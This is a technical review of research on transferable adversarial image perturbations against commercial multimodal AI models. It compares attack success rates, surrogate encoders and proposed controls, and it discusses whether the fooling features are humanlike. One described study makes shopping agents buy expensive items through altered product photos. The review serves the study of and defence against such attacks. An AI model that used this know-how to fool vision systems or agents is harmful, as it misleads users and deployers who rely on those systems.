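Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used budgets from 2 to 16. In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs of images made from the same photograph. For example, one image was altered towards an elephant and the other towards a clock, and participants had to pick the one that looked more like an elephant, or more like a clock. They picked the image that the networks would have chosen only about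 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. This preference is so small that quite possibly nobody could have named the target.

The list of answers people are given can also make their agreement with machines look stronger than it is. Zhou and Firestone concluded in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people can reliably anticipate how a machine will label images designed to fool it, including some that look like television static. Dujmović and colleagues argue in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that participants were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the limited list of answers. When they controlled for the available answers, the selection of images and other design details, agreement fell almost to chance.

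The same objection partly applies to Menn and colleagues' 20 labels. A round yellow patch would be enough for someone to pick "lemon" from a list with few other yellow things. The high score still makes it likely that people saw real shapes, but the score would probably have been lower if they had answered freely.

A convincing test of M-Attack's perturbations would therefore ask people to name what they see before offering any list of answers. If a list followed, its wrong answers would need colours and layouts similar to the target's. The test would also need the random blotches described earlier as a control. Researchers could then compare how often people recognize the target in each perturbation with that perturbation's success on the victim models. If people recognized the target equally often in failed and successful perturbations, recognizability would not explain why some succeed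 and others fail.

### Controls for causation

A strong correlation between people recognizing the target and the attack succeeding would not establish what causes the error. Establishing the cause requires changing the perturbation after the search has finished. The table lists five ways to do this and the account each outcome would favour.

| Image tested | If the model still reports the target | If it no longer does |
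|---|---|---|
| Faint overlay of the target image, without optimization | Shared humanlike features, because the target's ordinary appearance is enough | Features that people do not use, or humanlike features that only optimization makes strong enough |
| Perturbation cut into patches and shuffled | Features that people do not use, unless the patches contain recognizable textures | Shared humanlike features, if the loss is due to the broken shapes |
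| Perturbation with its sign inverted | Shared humanlike features, because outlines survive inversion | No account in particular |
| Only the regions where people recognize the target | Shared humanlike features, if other regions of equal size do worse | Features that people do not use, with the target details as a by-product |
| Only the remainder | Features that people do not use, with the target details as a by-product | Shared humanlike features, if removing other regions of equal size does less harm |

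No published tests of commercial models appear to use faint overlays or inverted perturbations. There may also be none that use shuffled patches or selective removal, but this is less certain. None of these controls would test the explanation based on shared encoders or training data. Testing that explanation requires comparing different victim models.

An overlay is easy to make. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, blending a small share $\lambda$ of the target image into the source image changes it by

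$$\delta=\lambda\,(x_t-x_s),\qquad |\delta_i|\le\lambda .$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 16/255 keeps every change within the usual budget and gives a picture that is about 94 per cent ostrich and 6 per cent elephant. However, the overlay would probably be weaker than a real perturbation. If the pixel values of the two pictures were unrelated and evenly spread, they would differ by a third of the range on average, so the overlay's average change would be 0.021, compared with 0.030 for M-Attack. A fair test would raise the overlay's contrast until the averages matched, while keeping each change within the budget.

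Even if an overlay failed to fool the models, the perturbation could still work through humanlike features. A caricature can be easier to recognize than a photograph, and the optimization may similarly exaggerate a trunk or an ear. An overlay that worked as well as the perturbation would be much more informative than one that failed, because overlays are not fitted to any network.

Inversion is informative only if the attack still works afterward. An elephant's outline remains visible in a photographic negative, so a model that responds to outlines as people do might still report an elephant. But inverting a matched pattern reverses its effect on the toy detector, whether the pattern depicts an elephant or static. If the attack fails after inversion, the result is therefore compatible with all the accounts.

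Cutting a 224-pixel perturbation into 49 squares and shuffling them breaks up large shapes while preserving the fine pattern within each square. But it also moves each square to a part of the source image that it wasn't optimized for. M-Attack's crops move the source image and the perturbation together, so nothing in the search ensures that the perturbation works when it moves separately. Researchers could measure this effect by shifting the whole perturbation by 32 pixels and wrapping whatever leaves one side around to the other. Most of the target's shape would remain intact, so broken shapes could not explain a large drop in the attack's success rate.

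Flipping the perturbation serves a similar purpose. Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues added flipped perturbations to the original photographs as a control in their human experiments. A flip preserves the size of the changes and most of their other statistics. Veerabadran and colleagues report that turning the perturbation upside down largely eliminates its effect on networks. In an M-Attack test, a left-to-right flip would be more useful, because people recognize a mirrored elephant as easily as the original. If the mirrored perturbation still fooled the model, that would not be conclusive evidence of humanlike features, since a network trained on mirrored pictures may also respond to mirrored versions of features people can't recognize.

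A test that removes the recognizable regions needs a comparison that removes other regions of equal size, because weakening any perturbation reduces its success, as the tests with lower budgets showed. People who don't know the target should mark the recognizable regions, so that the researchers' expectations don't affect the choice. Reporting similarity scores as well as success rates would help, because if both halves of a perturbation contribute, removing either may push an image below the success threshold and make each half look indispensable.

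Selective removal still cannot separate a readable shape from an unreadable texture in the same pixels. To separate them, researchers would have to make new perturbations that people cannot read and test whether they transfer as well as the readable ones. *VEAttack* (2025) does part of this. It describes its perturbations as noise without semantic structure and reports that they impair multimodal models' answers. But the attack was designed to move the image away from its original content, which requires no information about a target, so the result doesn't show that unreadable noise can make a closed model describe a particular other picture.

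### Indirect evidence from commercial models

Some attacks on commercial models hint at what these controls might find. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes a universal attack, which applies one perturbation to many images. The paper sorts the models' answers by what they mention. GPT-4o named only the target in 16 per cent of cases and both source and target in another 38 per cent. In a further 24 per cent, it named both and described one as a layer. GPT-4 did the same in 10 per cent of cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

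GPT-4o's answers about layers are what we would expect if it processed the perturbation as a faint picture on top of another, much as a person might see it in an enlargement. This is modest evidence for shared humanlike features. A model that detects features of both an ostrich and an elephant might describe a layered image because layering would plausibly explain both, whether or not people can recognize those features.

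Zhao and colleagues compared successful and failed perturbations from M-Attack-V2 and found clearer target-related shapes in the successful ones. The M-Attack paper lacks such a comparison within a single method. Their evidence is a set of typical examples, however, and they do not count how often the difference appeared or have viewers judge the perturbations without knowing which had succeeded. They also note that the successful attacks tended to use neat, centrally placed targets. Such targets could both produce clearer shapes and be easier for the surrogates to match, so the shapes may not have caused the success.

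An example in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* suggests the opposite. The paper's method, VISTA, covers parts of the source image to find which ones a model's answer depends on, then allows larger changes to those parts. Its developers altered an image of a butterfly on pink flowers so that a model described a train in a rocky canyon. When they amplified the perturbation tenfold, they saw patterns that followed the butterfly's wings, the petals and the stem, but they do not mention any part of a train.

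If their description is right, a targeted attack can succeed even when its most visible content comes from the source image. The perturbation may mask the butterfly while less visible changes add the train, or the pattern may only reflect where VISTA permits large changes. This is a single example that the developers interpreted themselves, and a viewer who had not seen the butterfly might see something else in the pattern.

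The same paper includes an experiment that resembles a removal test, but it does not show what happens when someone removes the recognizable parts of the target from a finished perturbation. VISTA chose patches for their importance to the source image and optimized a new perturbation for each setting. When it concentrated the perturbation on very few patches, success on GPT-5 fell from 97 to about 59 per cent, so the effect seems to depend on more than a few important regions. Success also fell, to about 57 per cent, when VISTA spread the changes almost evenly. Even distribution cannot fully explain that drop, because M-Attack, which has no such regional limits, reached 96 per cent on GPT-5 in the developers' own tests.

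## Whether transfer depends on shared encoders and training data

Nearly every surrogate in this research is a CLIP encoder. If the closed models contain CLIP-like encoders, or encoders trained on similar captioned images, the perturbations may transfer for that reason. Transfer would then be weak evidence that separately developed models learn the same features.

Two models may share features because they have an encoder or training data in common, but this doesn't show whether people use those features too. Two copies of one encoder would share all their features, humanlike or not. The useful comparison is therefore between victim models that share an encoder or training data with the surrogate and victim models that don't.

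### Where the error arises

A multimodal model's error can arise in its vision component or in the language model that writes the answer. Many commercial models can write intermediate text, which companies call reasoning, before they answer, and customers can often choose how much. If the vision component still represented an ostrich and the language model misinterpreted its output, more reasoning might correct the error.

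Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, starting with none. More effort did not reliably reduce the success of O-Attack or MPCAttack. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded on 64 per cent of images without reasoning and on 70 per cent at high effort. That increase may be due to chance. The percentages are whole numbers, which suggests that the test used 100 images, and with that many the standard error of the difference is more than 6 points.

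Earlier models gave similar results. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* reports that M-Attack succeeded on 94 per cent of images with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 95 per cent with GPT-4o. The rate was 81 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash with reasoning and 78 without, and 35 per cent on Claude 3.7 with reasoning and 37 without. M-Attack's developers suggest that reasoning takes place only in text, and that the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of each model have similar vision components.

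These results suggest that the error mostly arises before the reasoning begins. They don't prove it, because the task of describing a picture does little to make a model check its initial interpretation. Some trace of the source image may also survive. When Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a camera to match one of a busy street, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 described a composite scene. Seed 2.0 was also the hardest of their 24 models to fool, with attacks succeeding 49.2 per cent of the time.

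If the error does arise in the vision component, differences between the language models behind GPT, Claude and Gemini would be irrelevant. Counting fooled models would then overstate the evidence, because 24 models might use only a handful of independently developed encoders.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders cannot count the encoders in closed models. OpenAI withheld the model's architecture and how it assembled the training data from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Google disclosed slightly more in its first Gemini report, also from 2023, writing that the model's image encoding drew on three earlier Google systems, Flamingo, CoCa and PaLI. The encoders of Flamingo and CoCa learned to match images with text, much as CLIP did. Anthropic appears to have published nothing comparable about Claude. These disclosures concern older models, and the companies may have replaced the vision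 components since.

The developers of open models usually name their encoders. LLaVA-v1.6 uses CLIP, and Llama 4 has an encoder based on MetaCLIP, Meta's version of CLIP. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-VL2 use SigLIP, which Google trained on captioned images with a different loss function. InternVL 3.5 uses InternViT, which was also trained to match images with text. If the closed models resemble these, most of them were trained on captioned images too, and it may be hard to find a victim model that wasn't.

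### Changing the surrogates

M-Attack's developers removed each of their three CLIP encoders in turn. Two of them, B/32 and B/16, are from OpenAI and use patches 32 and 16 pixels wide. The third, G/14, was trained on LAION-2B, is much larger, and uses 14-pixel patches.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without B/32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |
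| Without B/16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without G/14 | 66% | 39% | 17% |

Without B/32, the attack almost stops working on Claude 3.5 but works about as well as before on the other two models. Only 6 per cent of Claude's answers reach the loosest keyword level, about as many as with AttackVLM, which almost never transfers.

Overlapping training data does not easily explain this result. OpenAI trained B/32 and B/16 on the same 400 million images, so if similar training images were the reason, both encoders should have worked about equally well against Claude. They differ mainly in patch size. The M-Attack paper infers that Claude responds to consistent overall content, which large patches favour, while GPT-4o and Gemini respond more to detail. It is also possible that Claude 3.5's own encoder divided images much as B/32 does.

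Removing G/14 reduced attack success on GPT-4o and Gemini the most. The developers credit its small patches, but its size or training data could be responsible instead. G/14 was trained on LAION, whose captions come from the public web, where the companies presumably collected some of theirs. Nie and colleagues added a LAION-trained version of B/32 to O-Attack's surrogates, which raised average success only from 81.4 to 82.2 per cent. This is a weak test of the data's effect because the surrogates already included G/14. Replacing only OpenAI's B/32 with the LAION version would isolate that effect.

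M-Attack's developers also tried replacing one of the CLIP encoders with BLIP-2, an open model that connects an image encoder to a language model. The attack succeeded more often on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 but less often on Claude 3.5, and they conclude that no set of surrogates suits every victim model. BLIP-2's image encoder also belongs to the CLIP family, although they count BLIP-2 as a different architecture.

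O-Attack's average success on six commercial models, each from a different company, falls from 81.4 per cent with three CLIP encoders to 60.0 per cent with one. A perturbation fitted to a single encoder still fools these models more than half the time on average. Either all six models have a lot in common with that encoder, or the encoder has learned features that most vision systems learn. Varying the number of CLIP encoders cannot show which explanation is correct.

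MPCAttack comes closer to testing whether transfer depends on shared encoders and training data. Nie and colleagues report that it uses DINOv2 and a small multimodal model, InternVL3-1B, as surrogates alongside its CLIP encoders. Meta trained DINOv2 on pictures without captions, to produce similar outputs from different views of the same picture. If DINOv2 helps a perturbation transfer, the surrogate and victim model don't need to have learned from the same captions.

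MPCAttack succeeded far more often than M-Attack in Nie and colleagues' tests, but it also uses text about the images, so the improvement may have nothing to do with DINOv2. M-Attack-V2, which uses only four CLIP encoders, did about as well as MPCAttack on average. The mix of surrogates again seems to suit some victim models better than others. MPCAttack did 11 points better than M-Attack-V2 on Gemini 3.1 and 13 points worse on Grok 4.3. With 1,000 images, these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, although the two methods differ in more than their surrogates.

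A perturbation made on DINOv2 alone would be more informative. If it led closed models to describe the target image, shared captions could not explain the transfer. A failure would be harder to interpret, because DINOv2 may represent a picture's appearance in a way poorly suited to describing its content.

### Changing the victim's encoder

The opposite test keeps the perturbation fixed and varies the encoder. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, included a small comparison of this kind in a study of AI shopping agents. They altered product photographs so that an agent told to buy the cheapest item would choose an expensive one. They limited the perturbation to 8, half the usual limit.

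| Encoder | Share of trials in which the agent chose the expensive item |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP | 52% |
| SigLIP | 45% |
| InternViT | 39% |

This appears to match what the common-origin account predicts, but Qian and Kang call the comparison preliminary and warn against treating the figures as definitive estimates for the different encoders. The 82 per cent for CLIP also equals the rate in their main test, where they had full access to the model under attack. The comparison may therefore show the usual drop in success when an attack moves from a known model to an unknown one, which would also occur between two versions of CLIP.

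The measure is also weak for this purpose. Each trial offered one expensive and one cheap item, so an agent that could no longer connect prices with products would pick the expensive one about half the time. The agents in the main test picked it in 4 per cent of trials with unaltered photographs and 7 per cent with random noise. The perturbations clearly affected the other three encoders, but rates between 39 and 52 per cent could result simply from agents failing to connect prices with products.

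Moreover, all four encoders learned from images paired with text. The comparison varies the encoder and its training method but never removes the captions.

Nie and colleagues' results on open models allow a larger comparison, because the developers of these models have named the encoders. The victim models all received the same altered images.

| Victim model | Encoder | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
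| LLaVA-v1.6 | CLIP | 73.9% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | SigLIP | 62.9% | 95.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 | InternViT | 61.0% | 90.4% |
| Llama 4 | Based on MetaCLIP | 55.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 | SigLIP | 26.6% | 71.4% |

LLaVA, the only model here with one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, was the easiest to fool with either method. M-Attack scored 11 points higher on LLaVA than on DeepSeek-VL2, while O-Attack scored almost the same on both. O-Attack, the stronger method, therefore seems to depend less on the surrogate and victim being closely related.

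Encoder family explains little of the remaining variation. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-VL2 both use SigLIP, yet their rates differ by 24 points with O-Attack and 36 with M-Attack. Something else must matter, such as later training or how each model prepares images. Gemma 3 resizes images to 896 by 896 pixels before encoding them, and resizing a small image may smooth the fine structure these perturbations seem to depend on.

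O-Attack did better than earlier methods on all 24 models, which Nie and colleagues take as a sign that it does not need a close architectural match. The absolute success rates are better evidence than the improvements, since a method could beat earlier ones on every model and still work best on models related to CLIP. The high rates on DeepSeek-VL2 and InternVL show that the victim model need not contain CLIP itself, but not whether it must have learned from captioned images.

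### Transfer within and between families

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared related and unrelated victims more systematically, although its attacks were untargeted. The surrogate was a CLIP model with a vision transformer. One victim was also a CLIP model, but with a convolutional network, an older design that doesn't divide the image into a grid of patches. The other two, ALBEF and TCL, also match images with text, but they process the two together more closely than CLIP does. An attack succeeded if the right caption no longer ranked first for the image.

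| Method | Convolutional CLIP | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.5% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| SGA | 53.7% | 22.8% | 25.3% |
| GLEAM | 79.3% | 51.8% | 50.3% |
| DeBias-Attack | 83.0% | 61.5% | 65.0% |

PGD, the simplest of these methods, changes only the image. Yu and colleagues' DeBias-Attack also replaces a word in the caption, so the changes to the image account for only part of its success.

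Every method in the table transferred best to the other CLIP model, which is convolutional, even though ALBEF's image encoder is a vision transformer like the surrogate's. Similar architecture therefore can't be the reason. The two CLIP models share their training data and the task that OpenAI trained them on. Of the results on open models, this result is the clearest evidence that common origin contributes to transfer.

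Yu and colleagues then looked for the part of a perturbation that depends on the surrogate alone. They optimized perturbations on images with almost no content, using either random noise that changed at every step or the average of all pictures in the dataset. When added to ordinary photographs, these perturbations still fooled the surrogate. They lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL than perturbations made on real photographs did, but their transfer to the convolutional CLIP declined less.

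They call the component responsible surrogate-specific bias. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* likewise treats a mismatch between surrogate and target model as an obstacle to transfer. DeBias-Attack tries to weaken the component. If $g$ is the gradient of the ordinary attack and $r$ the gradient obtained with the perturbation from the nearly empty image, the corrected direction is

$$d=g-\beta\,\frac{\max(g\cdot r,\,0)}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r .$$

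The fraction measures how far $g$ points in the direction of $r$. With $\beta=0.9$, the formula removes 90 per cent of the component of $g$ along $r$ and leaves the component at right angles to $r$ unchanged. The method then adds $d$ to the gradient of the final perturbation, so it reduces the surrogate's influence without eliminating it.

With this surrogate, DeBias-Attack beat GLEAM, the best earlier method, by about 4 points on the convolutional CLIP, 10 on ALBEF and 15 on TCL. We would expect larger gains on the unrelated ALBEF and TCL if the correction works as intended, although the convolutional CLIP also had less room for improvement. With TCL as the surrogate, DeBias-Attack did worse than GLEAM on the related ALBEF (93.4 per cent compared with 98.2) but about 2 points better on both CLIP models. With ALBEF as the surrogate, it did not do worse than GLEAM on TCL, so the pattern is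 not consistent.

These results suggest that some features work across model families and others only within one. A targeted perturbation probably relies more on features that work across families, because it has to convey a particular picture.

### Similar arrangements of images

Researchers can also compare encoders without attacking them. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two networks arrange the same images in a similar way. The researcher passes $n$ images through both networks and records the internal values at one layer of each. This gives two tables, $X_i$ and $X_j$, with one row per image. After subtracting the average of each column, the researcher computes

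$$\mathrm{CKA}(X_i,X_j)=\frac{\lVert X_j^{\top}X_i\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_i^{\top}X_i\rVert_F\,\lVert X_j^{\top}X_j\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

The product $X_iX_i^{\top}$ has one entry for every pair of images, measuring how similar the two images are at that layer. CKA is also the cosine similarity between the two networks' lists of these entries, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

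Suppose each network gives an image a single value. The first gives an elephant 1, a horse 0 and a boat −1. If the second gives them 10, 0 and −10, or −1, 0 and 1, the CKA is 1, because the images have the same relations to one another. If the second gives them 1, −2 and 1, the CKA is 0. The measure ignores scale and rotation, so it can compare networks with different numbers of internal values.

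Nie and colleagues used CKA to compare surrogates with two open victim models, and found that a surrogate and victim can be more alike before their final layers than at them. This was true of the surrogate G/14 and the victim InternVL 3.5. InternVL 3.5 is the more interesting case because the other victim, LLaVA-v1.6, itself contains a CLIP encoder. The encoders of G/14 and InternVL 3.5 thus seem to have more in common than a comparison of their final outputs would suggest.

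O-Attack makes use of this by comparing images at several late layers. At each one, it moves the altered image closer to the target image, and closer to captions of the target than to captions of the source. Randomly switching off parts of the encoders keeps the perturbation from relying on a few internal values. If $\mu$ is the average similarity score over surrogates and random crops, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the scores, the program maximizes

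$$\mu-\lambda\sigma^2$$

for images and captions separately and adds the two results, giving the captions their own weight. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for disagreement among the surrogates.

In versions without the random switching, using the late layers raised average success on the six commercial models from 60.7 to 71.2 per cent. This is indirect evidence that the closed models also have something in common with CLIP's late layers. It doesn't measure how similar they are, because comparing several layers could help simply by preventing overfitting to the last one.

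Even a high CKA would not guarantee transfer, because researchers compute it on ordinary pictures. Suppose two toy detectors have the same weights for coarse patterns and unrelated weights for fine ones, and the test pictures contain only coarse patterns. The two detectors' scores match on every picture, so their CKA is 1. A perturbation that follows the first detector's fine weights raises that detector's score sharply but affects the second no more than random noise would.

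Nie and colleagues' own analysis shows how much more a guarantee would require. Suppose the victim model's similarity score $R$ equals a weighted average of the surrogates' scores, apart from an error of at most $\eta$. Then

$$R\ \ge\ \mu-\sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma-\eta ,$$

where $\kappa$ measures how unequal the weights are. A victim identical to one of three surrogates has $\kappa=2$ and $\eta=0$. If the average score is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.1, this victim's score is at least $0.6-0.14=0.46$. The formula states the common-origin account in an exact form, because the guarantee weakens as the victim departs from the surrogates. For a closed model, nobody outside the company can measure $\kappa$ or $\eta$, and Nie and colleagues say that CKA does not supply them.

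For open models, researchers could at least check whether an encoder's similarity to CLIP, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), predicts the attack's success. Gemma 3 would be a good test because it was much harder to fool than LLaVA or InternVL. If its encoder turned out to represent images much as CLIP does, this similarity would explain little about transfer.

### Changes to pixels and changes to internal values

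Two networks can give the same answers with entirely different internal values. Suppose the first network turns an image $x$ into internal values $Ax$ and computes its answer as $w\cdot Ax$. The second network rotates the internal values with a matrix $Q$ and rotates its weights to match. Its answer is

$$(Qw)\cdot(QAx)=w\cdot Ax ,$$

so the two agree on every image, and their CKA is 1. A pixel change $\delta$ also moves both answers by the same amount, $w\cdot A\delta$.

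If someone instead adds a list of numbers $r$ directly to the internal values, the first answer changes by $w\cdot r$ and the second by $(Qw)\cdot r$. For a random rotation, the two changes are almost unrelated. With 512 internal values, a list chosen to have the largest possible effect on the first network typically has about 4 per cent of that effect on the second. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta et al., 2025) proves a result of this kind for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. It argues that attacks on the input can transfer, but attacks on internal representations transfer only if those representations are geometrically aligned.

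The distinction may explain a result that seems to conflict with the success of M-Attack and O-Attack. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that images optimized to change a language model's behaviour mostly failed to transfer between open multimodal models. Such an image depends on how one particular language model responds to the numbers it receives. The perturbations that make a model report an elephant only need to change what the vision component represents, and every vision component receives the same pixels.

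The perturbations can therefore work on closed models that don't encode images internally the way CLIP does, as long as those models respond to the same pixel patterns when they determine what a picture shows. This agreement could come from shared captions or from regularities in the pictures themselves, which an encoder may learn from any large collection of photographs.

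## Whether the shared features are humanlike

Adversarial perturbations may transfer between separately trained networks because the networks share features that people do not use. The best-known evidence for this is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019).

### Learning from perturbations

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. In a task with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

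$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \text{robust: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations. Suppose a feature averages 0.5 for dogs, the class +1, and −0.5 for cats, the class −1. Its correlation with the class is 0.5, so it is useful. If a perturbation can shift the feature by at most 0.2, a correlation of at least 0.3 remains and the feature is also robust. If a perturbation can shift it by 0.8, the correlation can fall to −0.3, and the feature is non-robust because it then points to the wrong class.

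To test whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone, the researchers chose a new class for each training picture, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier classify it as a cat, then labelled the picture "cat", although a person still sees a dog. They trained new networks only on these pictures and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

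One version of the experiment used a random new class for each image. The other used a fixed rule that changed every dog to a cat, every cat to a frog, and so on. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10 and from Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine classes.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
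| Altered, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 10 per cent. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned from what people see would learn to call dogs cats and would get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. An accuracy of 43.7 per cent therefore means that the networks learned a good deal from the perturbations.

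Like Goodfellow and colleagues, Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by what networks learn in common, in this case non-robust features of the data. They trained five kinds of network on the fixed-rule pictures, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The kinds that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. Five is a small sample, but the explanation had predicted this pattern.

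This is the best case against the humanlike account because networks share these features and can use them to predict the right answer on new photographs, but people apparently cannot recognize them. However, the researchers inferred that people cannot recognize them from the fact that the altered dog still looks like a dog. A perturbation can be too faint to notice and still contain something recognizable, as Menn and colleagues' averaged perturbations do. The networks were also classifiers with nine or ten possible answers, so the perturbations had to convey much less than a scene of people riding an elephant.

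### The replies of 2019 and later work

Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that exploit a quirk of one classifier rather than any property of the data, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, one of several replies published in the journal *Distill* that August. According to Ilyas and colleagues, these perturbations do not transfer to other models, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Nakkiran's examples show that some adversarial perturbations don't need shared features, but they cannot explain perturbations that fool many models. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction and uses "adversarial bugs" only for blind spots of one particular set of weights.

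*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) raised a problem that matters more here. The new networks might have learned from faint traces of robust features in the perturbations. Goh attributed at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to such leakage when the new labels were random. Details of the target in the perturbations would be leakage of this kind, faint but readable. Leakage explains less of the result when the new labels followed a fixed rule, because training on the original object's much stronger robust features then pushes the network toward the wrong answer.

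The definition of a non-robust feature also covers combinations of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one, as Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. For example, an elephant's outline combined with a fragile quantity that carries no information would count as non-robust, although only the outline is useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but argue that such combinations would not have taught a network to classify unaltered photographs.

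The later paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are. It argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Classifying images into ten categories is a narrow test of that. CLIP's training is much broader, so results from small classifiers may not carry over to the encoders used as surrogates today.

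### Fragile parts of readable things

Non-robust features might also be fragments of features that people use. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish two possibilities. A non-robust feature may respond to an artefact of the dataset that is unrelated to the visible object. It may instead respond to a small part of the object, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose, which predicts the class well but looks meaningless without the rest of the animal.

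Researchers trained classifiers on relabelled pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and tested them on images meant to contain only robust features. To make each test image, they started from a random photograph and changed it until a robust classifier's internal values matched those for the intended picture. If non-robust features were all artefacts, a classifier that had learned only those should do no better than chance on these images.

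With random labels, the classifiers scored 21 to 23 per cent on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10 per cent, and 24 to 31 per cent on nine classes from ImageNet. With fixed-rule labels, where leakage would lower the score, they scored 11 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-10, hardly above chance, and 22 to 24 per cent on the ImageNet classes, about twice chance. Some of the test images may still have contained non-robust features, because a classifier that withstands small perturbations may use features that slightly larger ones can reverse.

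If this explanation is right, a feature can be both humanlike and non-robust. A perturbation might contain the texture of elephant skin, which people would recognize on an elephant but not when it is faintly overlaid on a picture of an ostrich. The sharp drop in success after a slight blur is consistent with such a texture, but also with one that people could not recognize at all.

### Surrogates with a little robustness

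In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer and colleagues then examined which surrogates work best for targeted attacks. They made a ResNet-50 robust by training it on perturbed images with the correct labels, and varied the size of the perturbations, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The table gives the share of altered images that other networks assigned to the target class, at the usual budget of 16.

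| Surrogate | Xception (convolutional) | ViT (vision transformer) | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Robust to changes of length 0.1 | 77.2% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Robust to changes of length 1 | 56.1% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

They conclude that slightly robust networks share features with every network they tested, whereas two ordinary networks may share few. Robust networks also tend to have features that are easier for people to interpret, so the improvement favours the view that the shared features are humanlike.

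But the benefit disappeared when the surrogate became much more robust. In another test, the researchers moved an image's internal representation towards that of a target picture and measured how similar the two became in other networks. For VGG-16, the similarity rose from 0.333 with an ordinary surrogate to 0.528 at a robustness of 0.1, then fell back to 0.333 at 5. If only readable features mattered, the most robust surrogates should have done best. Springer and colleagues suggest that these surrogates do not use non-robust features that ordinary networks depend on, so the perturbations leave those features unchanged. The attack probably still worked on the surrogates themselves, since a budget of 16 allows a perturbation of length 24 in a 224-pixel image.

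Attack success against highly robust networks kept rising with the surrogate's robustness. Transfer therefore seems to depend on features that the surrogate and the victim share. For ordinary victims, these appear to include both readable and fragile features.

M-Attack has since succeeded without robust surrogates. It averages over several ordinary encoders, which may select widely shared features much as slight robustness does. Researchers could test this by replacing the encoders with slightly and strongly robust versions. If the slightly robust ones again worked best against closed models, readable features alone would probably not explain the attack's success.

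### Many concepts in few dimensions

In all these explanations, a perturbation changes the picture's elephant features, whether or not people can recognize them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a mechanism that doesn't require this. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An encoder with 512 output numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents thousands of concepts, their directions must overlap.

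If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, and the directions have length 1, the network's internal state is $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$. When a later layer measures feature $j$, it obtains

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference from other features, and it stays small in an ordinary picture because few features are active. But suppose 100 other features each overlap with "elephant" by 0.1, and a perturbation activates each at a strength of 0.1. Together they add 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the measurement, as much as the "elephant" feature would add at full strength. Small effects add up as they do in the linear detector.

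Gorton and Lewis squeezed 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and found that networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool. Training on adversarial examples reduced the superposition. They also used a tool that splits a network's internal state into features to study ResNet-18, a real image classifier. In its last stage, adversarial images activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for unaltered images. They cannot say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes, because nobody can yet adjust it directly in a real network.

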